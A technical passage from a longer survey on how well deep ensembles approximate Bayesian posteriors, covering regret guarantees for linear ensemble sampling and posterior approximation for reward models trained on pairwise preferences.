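At finite width, no formula gives the posterior, but a long simulation can approximate it. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* HMC simulates a particle sliding over a landscape where lower points are more probable settings of the weights. The particle is stopped at intervals to produce samples, and some stops are rejected to correct for errors in the simulation. The samples follow the posterior if the simulation runs long enough.

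For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, they ran three chains on 512 specialised processors and kept 240 samples from each. Each sample took about 70,000 passes through the training data, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training.

Izmailov and colleagues checked convergence by comparing the variation within each chain with the variation between chains. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a set of film reviews passed this check. Some individual weights clearly failed it, so the chains had not fully explored the space of weights. For predictions, though, HMC is probably the best reference available for networks of this size.

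Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles generalise well but make predictions that differ distinctly from HMC's. The ensembles were about as close to HMC as a standard form of Langevin sampling, and closer than variational inference, the family of methods that includes Bayes by Backprop. This supports part of each view, because ordinary ensembles approximate the posterior better than some more explicitly Bayesian methods but still differ from it noticeably. The comparison didn't include ensembles with random prior functions or He and colleagues' correction, so it doesn't show whether either would have removed the difference.

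The experiment also tested how useful the posterior is. HMC was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and slightly better at recognising images from other datasets. But it was the worst method tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and under heavy corruption even a single ordinary network was more accurate. Sharpening the posterior, which gives more weight to its most probable settings, made HMC considerably more robust to noise in the images. A more faithful posterior therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions on unfamiliar data. A wider one isn't always safer either, although He and colleagues' wider ensembles did better on late-season flights and on letters.

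Smaller comparisons suggest one reason why ensembles differ from the posterior. In a toy problem from the tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), an ensemble found several separate regions of probable weights, but its mean and standard deviation clearly differed from those of Markov-chain sampling. Each member settles at one point in a region, so the ensemble gives no estimate of the uncertainty around that point. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) adds variation around each point by combining ensembles with random regularisation methods such as dropout. On synthetic data and CIFAR images, these ensembles approximated the posterior more accurately than ordinary ones in several settings, including one with an architecture whose posterior Izmailov and colleagues had sampled with HMC.

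*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares ordinary ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian neural networks, in which each member has its own approximate posterior to better capture local uncertainty. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones generally predicted as well or better on test data similar to the training data.

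## The view that guarantees need enough optimism, not an exact posterior

Another way to judge an ensemble is by its regret in a bandit problem. Since 2017, theorists have been working out how large and how widely spread a linear ensemble must be to keep regret low.

### The algorithm

Linear ensemble sampling runs the procedure of Lemma 3 inside a bandit. An action with features $x$ has expected reward $x^\top\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ holds the unknown weights. The actions and $\theta^*$ have length at most 1, and the noise in the rewards has variance at most 1. A learner with $m$ ensemble members proceeds as follows:

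1. Before the first round, draw a standard Gaussian vector $\zeta^j$ for every member $j$.
2. In each round $t$, pick one member at random and take the action $X_t$ that has the highest predicted reward under its weights.
3. Observe the reward $Y_t$.
4. Draw a new noise value $\xi_t^j \sim N(0,1)$ for every member and update all the members.

Let $\Lambda_t = I/\lambda + \sum_{i\le t} X_iX_i^\top$ be the precision matrix after $t$ rounds, and let $\hat\theta_t$ be the ridge estimate from the unperturbed rewards. Member $j$ then has the weights

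$$\theta_t^j = \hat\theta_t + s_t\,\Lambda_t^{-1}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt\lambda}\,\zeta^j + \sum_{i\le t}\xi_i^jX_i\Big).$$

With $s_t=1$, this is the version Lu and Van Roy proposed, the anchored form of Lemma 3 for prior variance $\lambda$ and noise variance 1. A larger $s_t$ inflates the ensemble, widening the members' spread around $\hat\theta_t$ beyond the posterior's.

The learner only needs to store the sum in brackets for each member, so an update in round 10,000 takes no longer than one in round 1. Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023) acknowledge in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* that Thompson sampling still needs less computation than ensemble sampling in a linear model, where the posterior has a simple formula. They treat the linear case as a testing ground for an algorithm that people use with neural networks.

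### How the noise affects the data

In ensemble sampling, each member keeps its noise, and the noise influences which actions the learner takes, so the last condition of Lemma 3 fails.

Suppose a website can either leave a space empty, which is worth exactly 0, or show an advert whose value has the prior $N(0,1)$. If the ensemble has one member and its prior draw is negative, the website leaves the space empty. It learns nothing, so the member doesn't change, and the website never shows the advert. The exact posterior for the advert's value is still $N(0,1)$. But given this history, the member's weight is certainly negative, with a mean of −0.80 and a variance of 0.36.

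A positive draw also distorts the distribution. The website shows the advert and observes a reward $y$, and the posterior mean becomes $y/2$. The member's weight becomes $(y+\xi+\zeta)/2$, which averages $(y+0.80)/2$ because the website shows the advert only when $\zeta$ is positive.

With ten members, there is about a one in a thousand chance that all of them start out negative, in which case the website never shows the advert. Thompson sampling avoids this problem because it makes a fresh draw in each round. Its chance of leaving the space empty 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

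### The 2017 proof and a Bayesian repair

Lu and Van Roy tried to show that a large enough ensemble performs almost as well as Thompson sampling. If the sequence of actions is fixed in advance and Lemma 3 applies, the share of ensemble members that favour an action is close to the posterior probability that the action is best.

The proof required this closeness for every possible sequence of actions at once, because the members choose the sequence. With three actions and 20 rounds, there are about 3.5 billion sequences. But the order of the actions doesn't affect the fit, so Lu and Van Roy only had to consider how often each action occurs, which leaves 231 cases. They concluded that on the order of $K\log n/\varepsilon^2$ members are enough for $K$ actions and $n$ rounds, if we accept an extra loss per round of $\varepsilon$ times the gap between the best and worst actions.

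Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, found a mistake in the final step of the proof. The proof compares each of the ensemble's choices with the one Thompson sampling would make from the same history. It then adds up the regret of these hypothetical choices and treats the total as the regret of Thompson sampling, even though Thompson sampling would have collected a different history.

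The advert example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the advert is worth 1 and all the members start negative. The history never contains a reward for the advert, so a hypothetical Thompson sampler would choose it with probability 0.5 in every round and lose an average of 0.5 per round indefinitely. A real Thompson sampler would soon show the advert and learn that it is valuable. According to Janz and colleagues, Lu and Van Roy have confirmed the error in an updated manuscript.

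Qin and colleagues avoid the comparison with a separate run. They prove a bound on Bayesian regret for any algorithm, in terms of two distributions over actions that both depend on the history the algorithm itself collected. One is $\bar p_t$, the probability that the algorithm takes each action in round $t$, and the other is $p_t$, the posterior probability that each action is the best. The bound is

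$$\mathbb E[R_n] \le \iota\sqrt{d\,n\,H(A^*)} + \eta\sum_{t}\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[d_H^2(\bar p_t,p_t)\big]}.$$

$H(A^*)$ is the entropy of the best action under the prior, which is at most $\log K$, while $\iota$ and $\eta$ depend on the sizes of the rewards and the noise. The squared Hellinger distance $d_H^2$ is the sum of $(\sqrt{\bar p}-\sqrt{p})^2$ over the actions. If two actions each have posterior probability 1/2 of being best, but one is best in six of ten ensemble members and the other in four, the Hellinger distance is about 0.1. Under exact Thompson sampling the two distributions are the same, so only the first term remains.

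For ensemble sampling, the second term is at most $\eta n\sqrt{K\log(6nm)/m}$. The error per round depends on the ensemble size and does not shrink over time, so the ensemble has to grow with the number of rounds to keep the total near $\sqrt n$. Qin and colleagues give a size of about $Kn/d$. Later papers list it as $dn$ in their comparisons, which matches only if there are about $d^2$ actions. With 10 features, 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, both formulas give 100,000 members. Thompson sampling would need only 10,000 draws, one per round, so there would be no point in using an ensemble this large.

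### How optimism controls regret

The frequentist proofs don't compare the ensemble with the posterior at all. They use the fact that a learner who acts on an optimistic model either earns a good reward or learns something useful. Let $x^*$ be the best action. If the chosen member's weights $\theta_t$ are optimistic, then $X_t^\top\theta_t \ge x^{*\top}\theta^*$, and so

$$x^{*\top}\theta^* - X_t^\top\theta^* \;\le\; X_t^\top(\theta_t-\theta^*).$$

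The left side is the regret in this round. The right side is how much the member overestimates the action the learner just took. Large regret therefore requires a large overestimate, which the new observation helps to correct. If the member is pessimistic, regret can persist, because the member can underestimate the best action while correctly predicting the one the learner keeps choosing.

Janz and colleagues turn this into a general theorem, which extends earlier work on Thompson sampling by Abeille and Lazaric. Leaving out logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order

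$$\frac{b}{p}\,\sqrt{d\,n},$$

where $p$ is the smallest probability, over all rounds, of picking an optimistic model. The number $b$ limits how far the models may lie from the ridge estimate, measured in units of the posterior's standard deviation. Doubling the spread doubles the bound unless it also makes optimism more likely.

The 2023 paper applied the theorem to a slightly modified ensemble that randomly flips the sign of the chosen member's perturbation in each round. With on the order of $d\log n$ members, the regret is at most of order $d^{5/2}\sqrt n$. This was the first useful guarantee for a fixed truth, but it is larger than the $d^{3/2}\sqrt n$ known for Thompson sampling by a factor of $d$. The bound gets worse as the ensemble grows because the proof controls only the largest of the ensemble's $m$ perturbations, so the probability of picking an optimistic member could be as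 low as about $1/m$.

A learner could avoid that loss by taking, in each round, the action with the highest prediction from any member. The same proof then gives $d^{3/2}\sqrt n$. However, the learner has to search for the best action $m$ times in each round, which takes a lot of computation when there are many actions.

In 2024, Lee and Oh reached $d^{3/2}\sqrt n$ with random selection, but their ensemble needs on the order of $K\log n$ members, which is reasonable for a short list of actions. If the learner can choose any point in a $d$-dimensional ball, approximating the ball with a finite list takes on the order of $2^{d-1}$ actions, or about 500 million for $d=30$.

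### How far the inflation goes

The frequentist guarantee has to hold for any $\theta^*$ of length at most 1, including one that the data have so far made look unlikely. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the truth stays within a certain distance of the ridge estimate in all rounds. This distance, again in posterior standard deviations, is the confidence radius

$$\beta_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt\lambda} + \sqrt{2\log\frac1\delta + \log\det(\lambda\Lambda_t)}.$$

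The 2026 analysis by Janz and colleagues sets the inflation factor to $s_t = 40\beta_t$. A member counts as optimistic if its noise in the relevant direction is more than $1/40$ of that noise's standard deviation. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds this threshold 49% of the time.

For $d=10$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, with the largest prior variance the theorem allows, $\lambda=1/80$, the confidence radius is about 12 at the start and at most 15 at the end. The ensemble's spread is therefore about 480 to 600 times as large as the posterior's. Before the first round, each weight of each member has a standard deviation of about 54, although the vector of true weights has length at most 1.

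Without inflation, the noise would have to exceed the radius, and the chance that a standard Gaussian exceeds 12 is less than one in $10^{30}$. This condition is sufficient for optimism but not necessary, since much less noise is enough when the truth lies close to the ridge estimate. The proof inflates the ensemble so heavily because it has to cover a truth at the edge of the confidence region.

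Agrawal and Goyal introduced inflation in 2013 to prove a frequentist bound for Thompson sampling. They inflated by a factor of about $\sqrt{d\log n}$, or 10 in this example. The radius and the length of a Gaussian noise vector each contribute a factor of about $\sqrt d$ to $b$. The resulting rate is $d^{3/2}\sqrt n$, which is worse than the $d\sqrt n$ that the best bandit algorithms achieve.

An ensemble with so much spread would work poorly for pessimism, because the penalty on a reward model's scores would be hundreds of times larger than the posterior uncertainty justifies. The regret guarantee covers only how well the members explore.

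### Keeping a tenth of the members optimistic

In 2026, Janz and colleagues removed the extra factor of $d$ by proving that at least a tenth of the members remain optimistic in every round. This is difficult to prove because each member keeps its noise, so if most members become pessimistic at the same time, they may stay that way for many rounds.

The proof starts with one direction $u$ in the space of weights. A member's noise in this direction is a running sum, and the action $X_t$ adds the Gaussian term $\xi_t^j\,(u^\top X_t)$, which has variance $(u^\top X_t)^2$. The sum can therefore be represented as a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose value after time $\tau$ has variance $\tau$. Each action advances time by $(u^\top X_t)^2$, and the path's value at that time is the new sum.

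All members train on the same actions, so their paths advance together. Earlier noise can affect how fast they advance, because it influences the choice of actions, but it has no other effect. The paths themselves are independent. If enough of them are high at every possible time, it doesn't matter when the learner reads them.

In the example above, the clock starts at 80 and ends at no more than 10,080. The proof uses the threshold $1/20$ instead of $1/40$ to leave a margin for later steps. At any single time $\tau$, about 48% of the paths are expected to lie above $\sqrt\tau/20$. To cover all times, the proof divides the period into 1,210 short intervals, each ending about 0.4% later than it starts. Each path has at least a 20% chance of staying above the threshold throughout a given interval. The chance that fewer than a tenth of the paths do so is at most $e^{-m/40}$ per interval. About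 470 members are enough to keep the total chance of failure over all 1,210 intervals below 1%.

The learner doesn't know which direction matters, because that depends on the best action. So the proof covers the sphere of directions with a fine grid and requires the tenth to hold at every grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$, but the ensemble size depends only on the logarithm of that number, which contributes a factor of $d$. The ensemble size is therefore of order $d\log n$.

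The argument relies on Gaussian noise, which makes the Brownian representation exact. Janz and colleagues conjecture that other noise, such as random values of ±1, would also work. The argument also relies on all members sharing one clock. If members trained on different data, as they do under a bootstrap, each would have its own clock, and one would have to prove that the clocks don't stop at unfavourable moments for many members at once.

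### What the constants mean

The theorem requires $m \ge 2000\,d\log(n/\delta)$. For $d=10$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is $20{,}000\times 13.8$, or about 276,000 members, more than 27 times the number of rounds. With the same $d$ and $\delta$, the formula gives fewer members than rounds only in runs of more than about 350,000 rounds.

Most of this number comes from simplifying the formula. With the same values, about 4,800 members satisfy the condition that the proof uses before its final simplification. Even fewer may be enough, because the proof adds up the chances of failure over many intervals and directions as if the failures never overlapped.

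The regret bound also has large constants. In this example, the constants from the proof give a bound of about 330 million, but regret over 10,000 rounds can't exceed 20,000 because each round adds at most 2. The bound becomes informative only after hundreds of trillions of rounds. The theorem is useful for showing how regret and ensemble size grow with $d$ and $n$, but not for choosing an ensemble size in practice.

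Experiments suggest that much smaller ensembles work. In a simulation with 30 features and 10,000 rounds, Hwang and Oh replaced the constant 2000 with 1, which gave an ensemble of 553 members. Its regret was comparable to that of their own algorithm, which used 178 members.

### Refreshing the ensemble

Hwang and Oh also reduce the size in theory. Their algorithm replaces all the members' accumulated noise whenever the precision in some direction has more than doubled since the last replacement. The new noise has the current posterior's covariance multiplied by the inflation factor, so each member becomes a new draw of the kind used in inflated Thompson sampling. Between replacements, the members keep their noise as before.

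Refreshes are rare, with at most 37 in the example with 10 features and 10,000 rounds. The Brownian clock at most doubles between two refreshes, so the proof needs far fewer intervals and can use a coarser grid of directions. The number of members falls to the order of $d\log d + d\log\log n$. The second term hardly grows with $n$, since $\log\log n$ is 2.2 for 10,000 rounds and 2.9 for 100 million.

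The table compares the results. Its last column leaves out all constants and uses 10 features, 10,000 rounds and, where it matters, 100 actions.

| Analysis | Regret, without logarithmic factors | Order of ensemble size | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, Bayesian regret | $\sqrt{dn}$ | $Kn/d$ | 100,000 |
| Janz and colleagues, 2023 | $d^{5/2}\sqrt n$ | $d\log n$ | 92 |
| Lee and Oh, 2024 | $d^{3/2}\sqrt n$ | $K\log n$ | 921 |
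| Janz and colleagues, 2026 | $d^{3/2}\sqrt n$ | $d\log n$ | 92 |
| Hwang and Oh, 2026 | $d^{3/2}\sqrt n$ | $d\log d + d\log\log n$ | 45 |

Hwang and Oh also prove a bound of order $d\sqrt{n\log K}$ for problems with $K$ actions in each round, whose features don't depend on the learner's earlier choices. This improves on $d^{3/2}\sqrt n$ when $K$ is less than about $e^d$, which is about 22,000 for ten features.

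Refreshing is easy in a linear model because the posterior covariance has a formula, so the learner can sample from the posterior directly. A neural network has no such formula, so a designer would have to perturb the whole history again and retrain each member on it, which is the work that ensemble sampling was meant to avoid.

### Why half the dimension is too few

Janz and colleagues also show that ordinary ensemble sampling can fail completely if $m \le d/2$. Suppose the learner can choose any action in the unit ball. The best action under a model with weights $\theta$ is then the unit vector in the direction of $\theta$.

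At the start, the members' weights point along the random vectors $\zeta^1,\dots,\zeta^m$. Let $U$ be the span of these vectors. The first action lies in $U$, and training on it changes each member's weights only by a multiple of that action. The weights therefore stay in $U$, and so does the next action. By induction, every action lies in $U$.

$U$ has at most $m$ dimensions, so if $m\le d/2$, at least as many dimensions lie outside $U$ as inside it. For a randomly oriented $\theta^*$ of length 1, there is therefore at least an even chance that at most half of its squared length lies inside $U$. In that case, the best reward available in $U$ is at most $\sqrt{1/2}\approx 0.71$, compared with 1 for the best action in the whole ball, so the learner loses at least 0.29 in every round.

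With two features and one member, the learner can only choose actions along one line. If $\theta^*$ is at 60 degrees to that line, no action on it earns more than 0.5. More inflation doesn't help, because it lengthens the weights but leaves them in $U$.

The argument rules out ensembles of up to 2,048 members for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, but it depends on the set of actions. When the learner chooses from a finite list, such as a few candidate answers to a prompt, the best answer under a model needn't point in the direction of the model's weights. That answer's features can therefore take the ensemble outside the initial span.

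The proof also doesn't cover Hwang and Oh's algorithm, although they describe the bound as an intrinsic barrier for ensemble sampling. Their refreshes draw new noise in all $d$ dimensions, so the members leave the original span. A refreshed ensemble with fewer than $d/2$ members might therefore still work, but no current guarantee covers that case.

### Small errors in the posterior can cause large regret

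An ensemble that is close to the posterior may still have high regret. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) prove in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that a learner's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if it always samples from an approximation whose divergence from the exact posterior stays below a small constant.

This can happen through too much exploration. Suppose an approximation samples from the posterior 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time from the part of the posterior in which the worse of two arms looks better. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior to the approximation is at most about 0.01, but the learner plays the worse arm in at least 1% of rounds, even after the data have made clear which arm is better. The earlier bound on the loss from a single decision still holds, but a small loss in every decision adds up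 to linear regret.

Too little exploration can have the same effect. Suppose the posterior gives a 90% probability that arm 2 is better, but arm 1 is actually better. An approximation that is certain arm 2 is better always chooses it. The approximation's divergence from the posterior, now measured in the opposite direction, is $\log(1/0.9)\approx 0.105$. If rewards from arm 2 reveal nothing about the difference between the arms, the posterior probability stays at 90%, so the divergence doesn't change and the learner never tries arm 1.

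Phan and colleagues repair this second failure by making the learner occasionally choose an arm at random. The probability of a random choice may fall to zero, as long as the expected number of such choices grows without bound. A probability of $1/t$ in round $t$ meets this condition and adds only about ten random choices in 10,000 rounds. The posterior then concentrates on the better arm, and the divergence of an approximation that kept choosing the worse arm would grow until it exceeded the limit. The theorem guarantees that the average loss per round goes to zero, but gives no rate. The random choices do not repair the first failure, where the approximation wastes a fixed share of rounds however much data the learner has.

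These theorems don't depend on the 2017 proof, but their application to ensemble sampling does. Phan and colleagues rely on Lu and Van Roy's analysis for the claim that on the order of $\log n$ members keep the ensemble within a constant divergence of the posterior. Qin and colleagues say that the flaw in the proof also affects this application, and that the repaired algorithm's low regret comes mainly from the forced exploration.

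Inflated ensembles can have low regret despite a large divergence from the posterior. If we treat an inflated member as a draw from a Gaussian 480 to 600 times as wide as the posterior, its divergence in the ten-dimensional example stays between 57 and 59. But the inflated spread still shrinks as data accumulate, so the members eventually agree on the best action. In the 99% example, by contrast, the probability of choosing the worse arm never falls below 1%. Long-run regret depends more on whether an approximation error keeps changing the learner's actions than on how large the error is.

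Excess spread can still increase regret in the short run. Phan and colleagues simulated two arms with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and a prior that wrongly favoured the second. Over 100 rounds, sampling from a distribution 4.5 times as wide as the posterior gave higher regret than exact Thompson sampling, and so did sampling from one 0.3 times as wide.

### The Bayesian reply

Researchers who see ensembles as approximate posteriors can answer that exact posterior samples are optimistic often enough without inflation. If the truth is drawn from the prior, as Bayesian regret assumes, then the truth and an exact posterior sample have the same distribution given the history. By symmetry, there is at least a one-half probability that the best reward under the sample is at least as high as the true best reward.

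The bound of Qin and colleagues reflects this. Their ensemble uses the true noise variance, and with enough members its Bayesian regret is at most of order $\sqrt{dn\log K}$. With 10 features and 100 actions, this is $6.8\sqrt n$, compared with $32\sqrt n$ for the frequentist bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt n$, again ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors. An informative prior tightens the Bayesian bound further by lowering the entropy of the best action. It can't tighten the frequentist bound, which has to hold for every possible true parameter.

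A Bayesian could also object to the prior in the 2026 theorem. With $\lambda = 1/80$ and ten features, the prior probability that the true weights have a length of 1 or more is about one in two trillion, but the theorem still covers true weights of length 1. The prior serves only to stabilise the estimate, and much of the inflation compensates for how badly such a prior can fit.

This reply is weak if the prior is a random network that a designer chose because it works well in experiments. A low average regret over functions drawn from that prior gives little assurance about the one reward function the learner faces. The Bayesian proof also needs an ensemble that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it doesn't yet justify the small, uninflated ensembles that people use.

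## Whether the argument survives pairwise preference labels

The exact linear result requires numerical labels with Gaussian noise, but an annotator who compares two answers records only a choice. Algorithm 1 still runs on such data because it works with any loss function, but the ensemble members are no longer exact posterior samples, even if the reward is a linear function of known features.

### The loss for one ensemble member

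Member $k$ scores an answer with $r_k(x,y) = f_\theta(x,y) + p_k(x,y)$, where $p_k$ is its fixed prior function. Let $y_i^+$ be the answer that the annotator chose in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ the other one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the member minimises

$$L_k(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_k(x_i,y_i^+) - r_k(x_i,y_i^-)\big) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\lambda$ is the prior variance of each weight. The noise variance has dropped out of the penalty because the logistic function already fixes how random the choices are. The scale of the prior therefore has a direct meaning. If the reward gap between two answers has a standard deviation of 1 under the prior, only about 0.3% of pairs have a preference stronger than 95 to 5. With a standard deviation of 10, about 77% do.

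Researchers at Google DeepMind have used both forms of the method. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses the anchored form, with ten small networks that take a language model's last-layer output as input and a penalty that pulls each network towards its initial weights. The penalty as printed is the distance from those weights, not the squared distance, so it wouldn't correspond to a Gaussian prior even in a linear model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses the additive form, with 100 fixed prior networks and 100 trainable ones. In both papers, every ensemble member trains on the same choices, and neither paper describes perturbing them.

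### Where the linear proof breaks

Suppose the reward is $\phi(x,y)^\top\theta$, and let $d_i$ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. In the anchored form, with a prior draw $\tilde\theta$, setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat\theta = \tilde\theta + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-\sigma(d_i^\top\hat\theta)\big)\,d_i .$$

The solution $\hat\theta$ appears on both sides of its equation, and on the right it is inside the logistic function, so it is no longer a linear function of the random draws. The step that showed it was Gaussian therefore fails. The posterior isn't Gaussian either, so matching its mean and covariance would no longer prove that the distributions are equal.

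The proof also relied on a posterior covariance that didn't depend on the labels. With preference labels, each comparison contributes $\sigma(g)\,(1-\sigma(g))$ to the precision, where $g$ is the estimated reward gap, which depends on the labels. A designer therefore can't set the size of the perturbation before fitting the model.

Some of the argument still holds with pairwise preference labels. Substituting $\theta=\tilde\theta+\delta$ still turns the anchored form into the additive one, because that step depends on the reward being linear and not on the loss. The penalized loss has a single minimum. In directions where no comparison provides information, each ensemble member keeps its prior draw, as it must to be a sample from the posterior.

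### Five wins out of five

Suppose answer A has beaten answer B in all five comparisons, and the prior on the reward gap $g$ is $N(0,1)$. The figures below are calculated for this example and are not experimental results.

The posterior density is proportional to $\sigma(g)^5e^{-g^2/2}$. Its peak, the posterior mode, is at about 1.18, the solution of $g=5\,\sigma(-g)$. At that point the five comparisons contribute a precision of 0.90 and the prior contributes 1. The Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the mode with the same curvature, therefore has a variance of $1/1.90=0.526$. The exact posterior, computed by numerical integration, has a mean of 1.24 and a variance of 0.546, so the approximation is good here.

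A member with prior draw $a$ solves $g = a + 5\,\sigma(-g)$. Near the mode, raising $a$ by 1 raises the solution by 0.526, so the members' variance is about $0.526^2=0.277$, half of what it should be. This is a linear approximation, and solving the equation exactly gives a variance of 0.296. Resampling the comparisons adds no variance, because every resample contains five wins for A.

The shortfall is larger in how often a member ranks B higher. The posterior probability that B is better is 4.2%, but a member ranks B higher only if its prior draw is below −2.5, which happens 0.6% of the time.

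| Procedure | Variance of the gap | Chance that B is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.546 | 4.2% |
| Laplace approximation | 0.526 | 5.2% |
| Prior draws only | 0.277 | 0.6% |
| Prior draws and resampling | 0.277 | 0.6% |
| Prior draws and random exponential weights | 0.354 | 3.6% |
| Prior draws and Gaussian gradient noise | 0.526 | 3.5% |

The variances in the last four rows use the linear approximation. The probabilities don't.

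If only the prior draws vary between members, the ensemble understates the posterior variance by a larger factor as data accumulates. If A and B win 25 comparisons each, the Laplace variance is 0.074, but the members' variance is only 0.0055. This is because the posterior variance is inversely proportional to the precision, while the variance due to the prior draws is inversely proportional to the precision squared.

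Removing the penalty causes a different failure. A larger gap always fits five wins better, so every member's gap grows throughout training. The differences between members also shrink towards zero. If one member starts with a gap of −1 and another with a gap of 1, the second has reached only 4.60 when the first reaches 4.55. A designer who omits the penalty therefore depends on stopping early, and the stopping time acts as an unstated prior.

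### Adding Gaussian noise of the right size

One repair adds the random term that the choices fail to supply. In the example, each member minimises

$$-5\log\sigma(g) + \tfrac12(g-a)^2 - \xi g, \qquad \xi\sim N(0,\,0.90).$$

The variance of $\xi$ equals the precision that the comparisons contribute at the mode, so the members' variance near the mode is $(1+0.90)/1.90^2=0.526$, which matches the Laplace variance. Adding Gaussian noise to a label coded as 0 or 1 has the same effect, because the label enters this loss only through a linear term. The match holds only to first order, and members far from the mode follow the actual loss rather than its quadratic approximation, so the chance that B is ahead is 3.5% rather than the 5.2% given by the Laplace approximation.

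A designer can sample exactly from the Laplace approximation by replacing the loss with its quadratic approximation at the mode. Each comparison then acts as a numerical measurement of the reward gap. In the example, a win counts as a measurement of 2.49 with noise variance 5.55, and combining five of these with the prior gives the correct mean of 1.18 and variance of 0.526. Lemma 3 applies to this substitute problem without change. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* relies on the more general fact that every Gaussian approximation is the exact posterior of some regression with the same features. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* uses the corresponding procedure, with noise matched to the curvature, to apply such approximations to large networks.

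The designer must find the mode before adding the noise, and recalculate both when new comparisons arrive. The samples are also only as accurate as the Gaussian they come from. A larger ensemble reproduces that Gaussian more closely but doesn't make the Gaussian a better approximation of the posterior.

### Random weights and the likelihood bootstrap

Randomly weighting the comparisons avoids calculating any curvature. In the five-win example, independent exponential weights with mean 1 give a total weight with mean 5 and variance 5. Together with the prior draws, this raises the members' variance to about 0.354. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a similar method for classification in their 2022 comparison of ensembles, where each observation had a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability. Those weights also have mean 1 and variance 1, so they would give the same 0.354 here. With them, one member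 in 32 would give all five comparisons zero weight and keep its prior draw.

The idea goes back to the weighted likelihood bootstrap of Newton and Raftery (1994), which draws random weights, finds the parameters that maximise the weighted likelihood, and repeats. In *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017) show that if the model is correct, the distribution of the samples and the posterior approach the same Gaussian as the amount of data grows. *Random weighting in LASSO regression* (2020) describes the same limit.

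If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the true probability of a win is $q$, the random weights add an average variance of $q(1-q)^2+(1-q)q^2=q(1-q)$ per comparison to the gradient, which equals the precision that a comparison contributes. With 25 wins each, random weights and prior draws together give a variance of 0.074, matching the Laplace approximation. With five wins out of five, the estimated probability of a win is 76%, which implies some losses, but the data contain none. The weights therefore contribute a gradient variance of only 0.28, when 0.90 is needed.

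This limit is less reassuring for language models. A reward model's training set can contain a hundred thousand comparisons and still have only a handful that bear on a rare kind of answer. The guarantee is weakest for those answers, where uncertainty matters most.

The original method has no prior, so after five wins the weighted likelihood has no finite maximum, whatever the weights. Adding a penalty alone would leave no variation in this example, because the method's weights sum to the number of observations and the five wins would always have a total weight of 5. The figure of 0.354 depends on letting that total vary.

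A later version, the weighted Bayesian bootstrap, adds a penalty and gives it a random weight too. *Weighted Bayesian Bootstrap for Scalable Bayes* (2018) presents the results as approximate posterior samples, but *Generative Bayesian Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025) calls the match with the posterior a conjecture. In the example, a random weight on a penalty centred at zero raises the variance to about 0.46, but every member's gap is positive, so none ranks B higher. For a pair with no comparisons, every member predicts a gap of exactly zero. The random weight can't replace a prior draw because it changes the strength of the penalty, while a prior draw changes where the penalty is centred.

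### Laplace approximations on the last layer

A Laplace approximation can also replace the ensemble. The designer trains one reward model, calculates the curvature of the loss at the trained parameters, and draws samples from the resulting Gaussian. The full curvature matrix is too large to store for a language model, so most work restricts it to the last layer. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, calculate it exactly for about 512 parameters on top of a frozen language model. Their matrix has about 260,000 entries, whereas the full matrix for a 70-million-parameter model would have nearly $5\times10^{15}$.

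For a linear last layer with fixed features, the precision matrix is

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(g_i)\big(1-\sigma(g_i)\big)\,d_i d_i^\top + \frac1\lambda I,$$

where $g_i$ is the predicted reward gap in comparison $i$. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, follows earlier work in leaving out the factor $\sigma(g_i)(1-\sigma(g_i))$. The factor changes whenever the model does, and without it the designer can add each new comparison to a running total.

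This shortcut changes the posterior. The factor is never more than 1/4, so leaving it out gives each comparison at least four times the weight it should have. In the five-win example, the variance falls from 0.526 to 0.167. *RewardUQ* multiplies the standard deviation by an adjustable constant, which can correct the overall scale. But a comparison with a predicted win probability of 50% should count about 25 times as much as one with a probability of 99%, and no single constant can restore that difference.

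The strength of the penalty also needs care. As printed, *RewardUQ* finds the mode from the average loss over the comparisons but the covariance from their sum. With the same penalty setting in both formulas, the mode corresponds to a prior variance $n$ times smaller than the covariance does. Its ensemble of small networks also minimises the average loss plus a fixed penalty, so, like dropout, it is insensitive to duplicated data. Dwaracherla and colleagues avoid this in their language-model work by reducing the penalty per batch as feedback accumulates, which keeps its weight constant relative to the summed loss, as a fixed prior requires.

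Other methods go beyond the last layer. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies a Laplace approximation to small trainable matrices inside the language model, and notes that this implicitly treats the network as linear near the solution. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead trains a model to infer a distribution over rewards from a few example preferences. It uses a family of distributions with a simple update formula, so its accuracy depends on how well that family fits.

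### Rewards are only defined up to an offset

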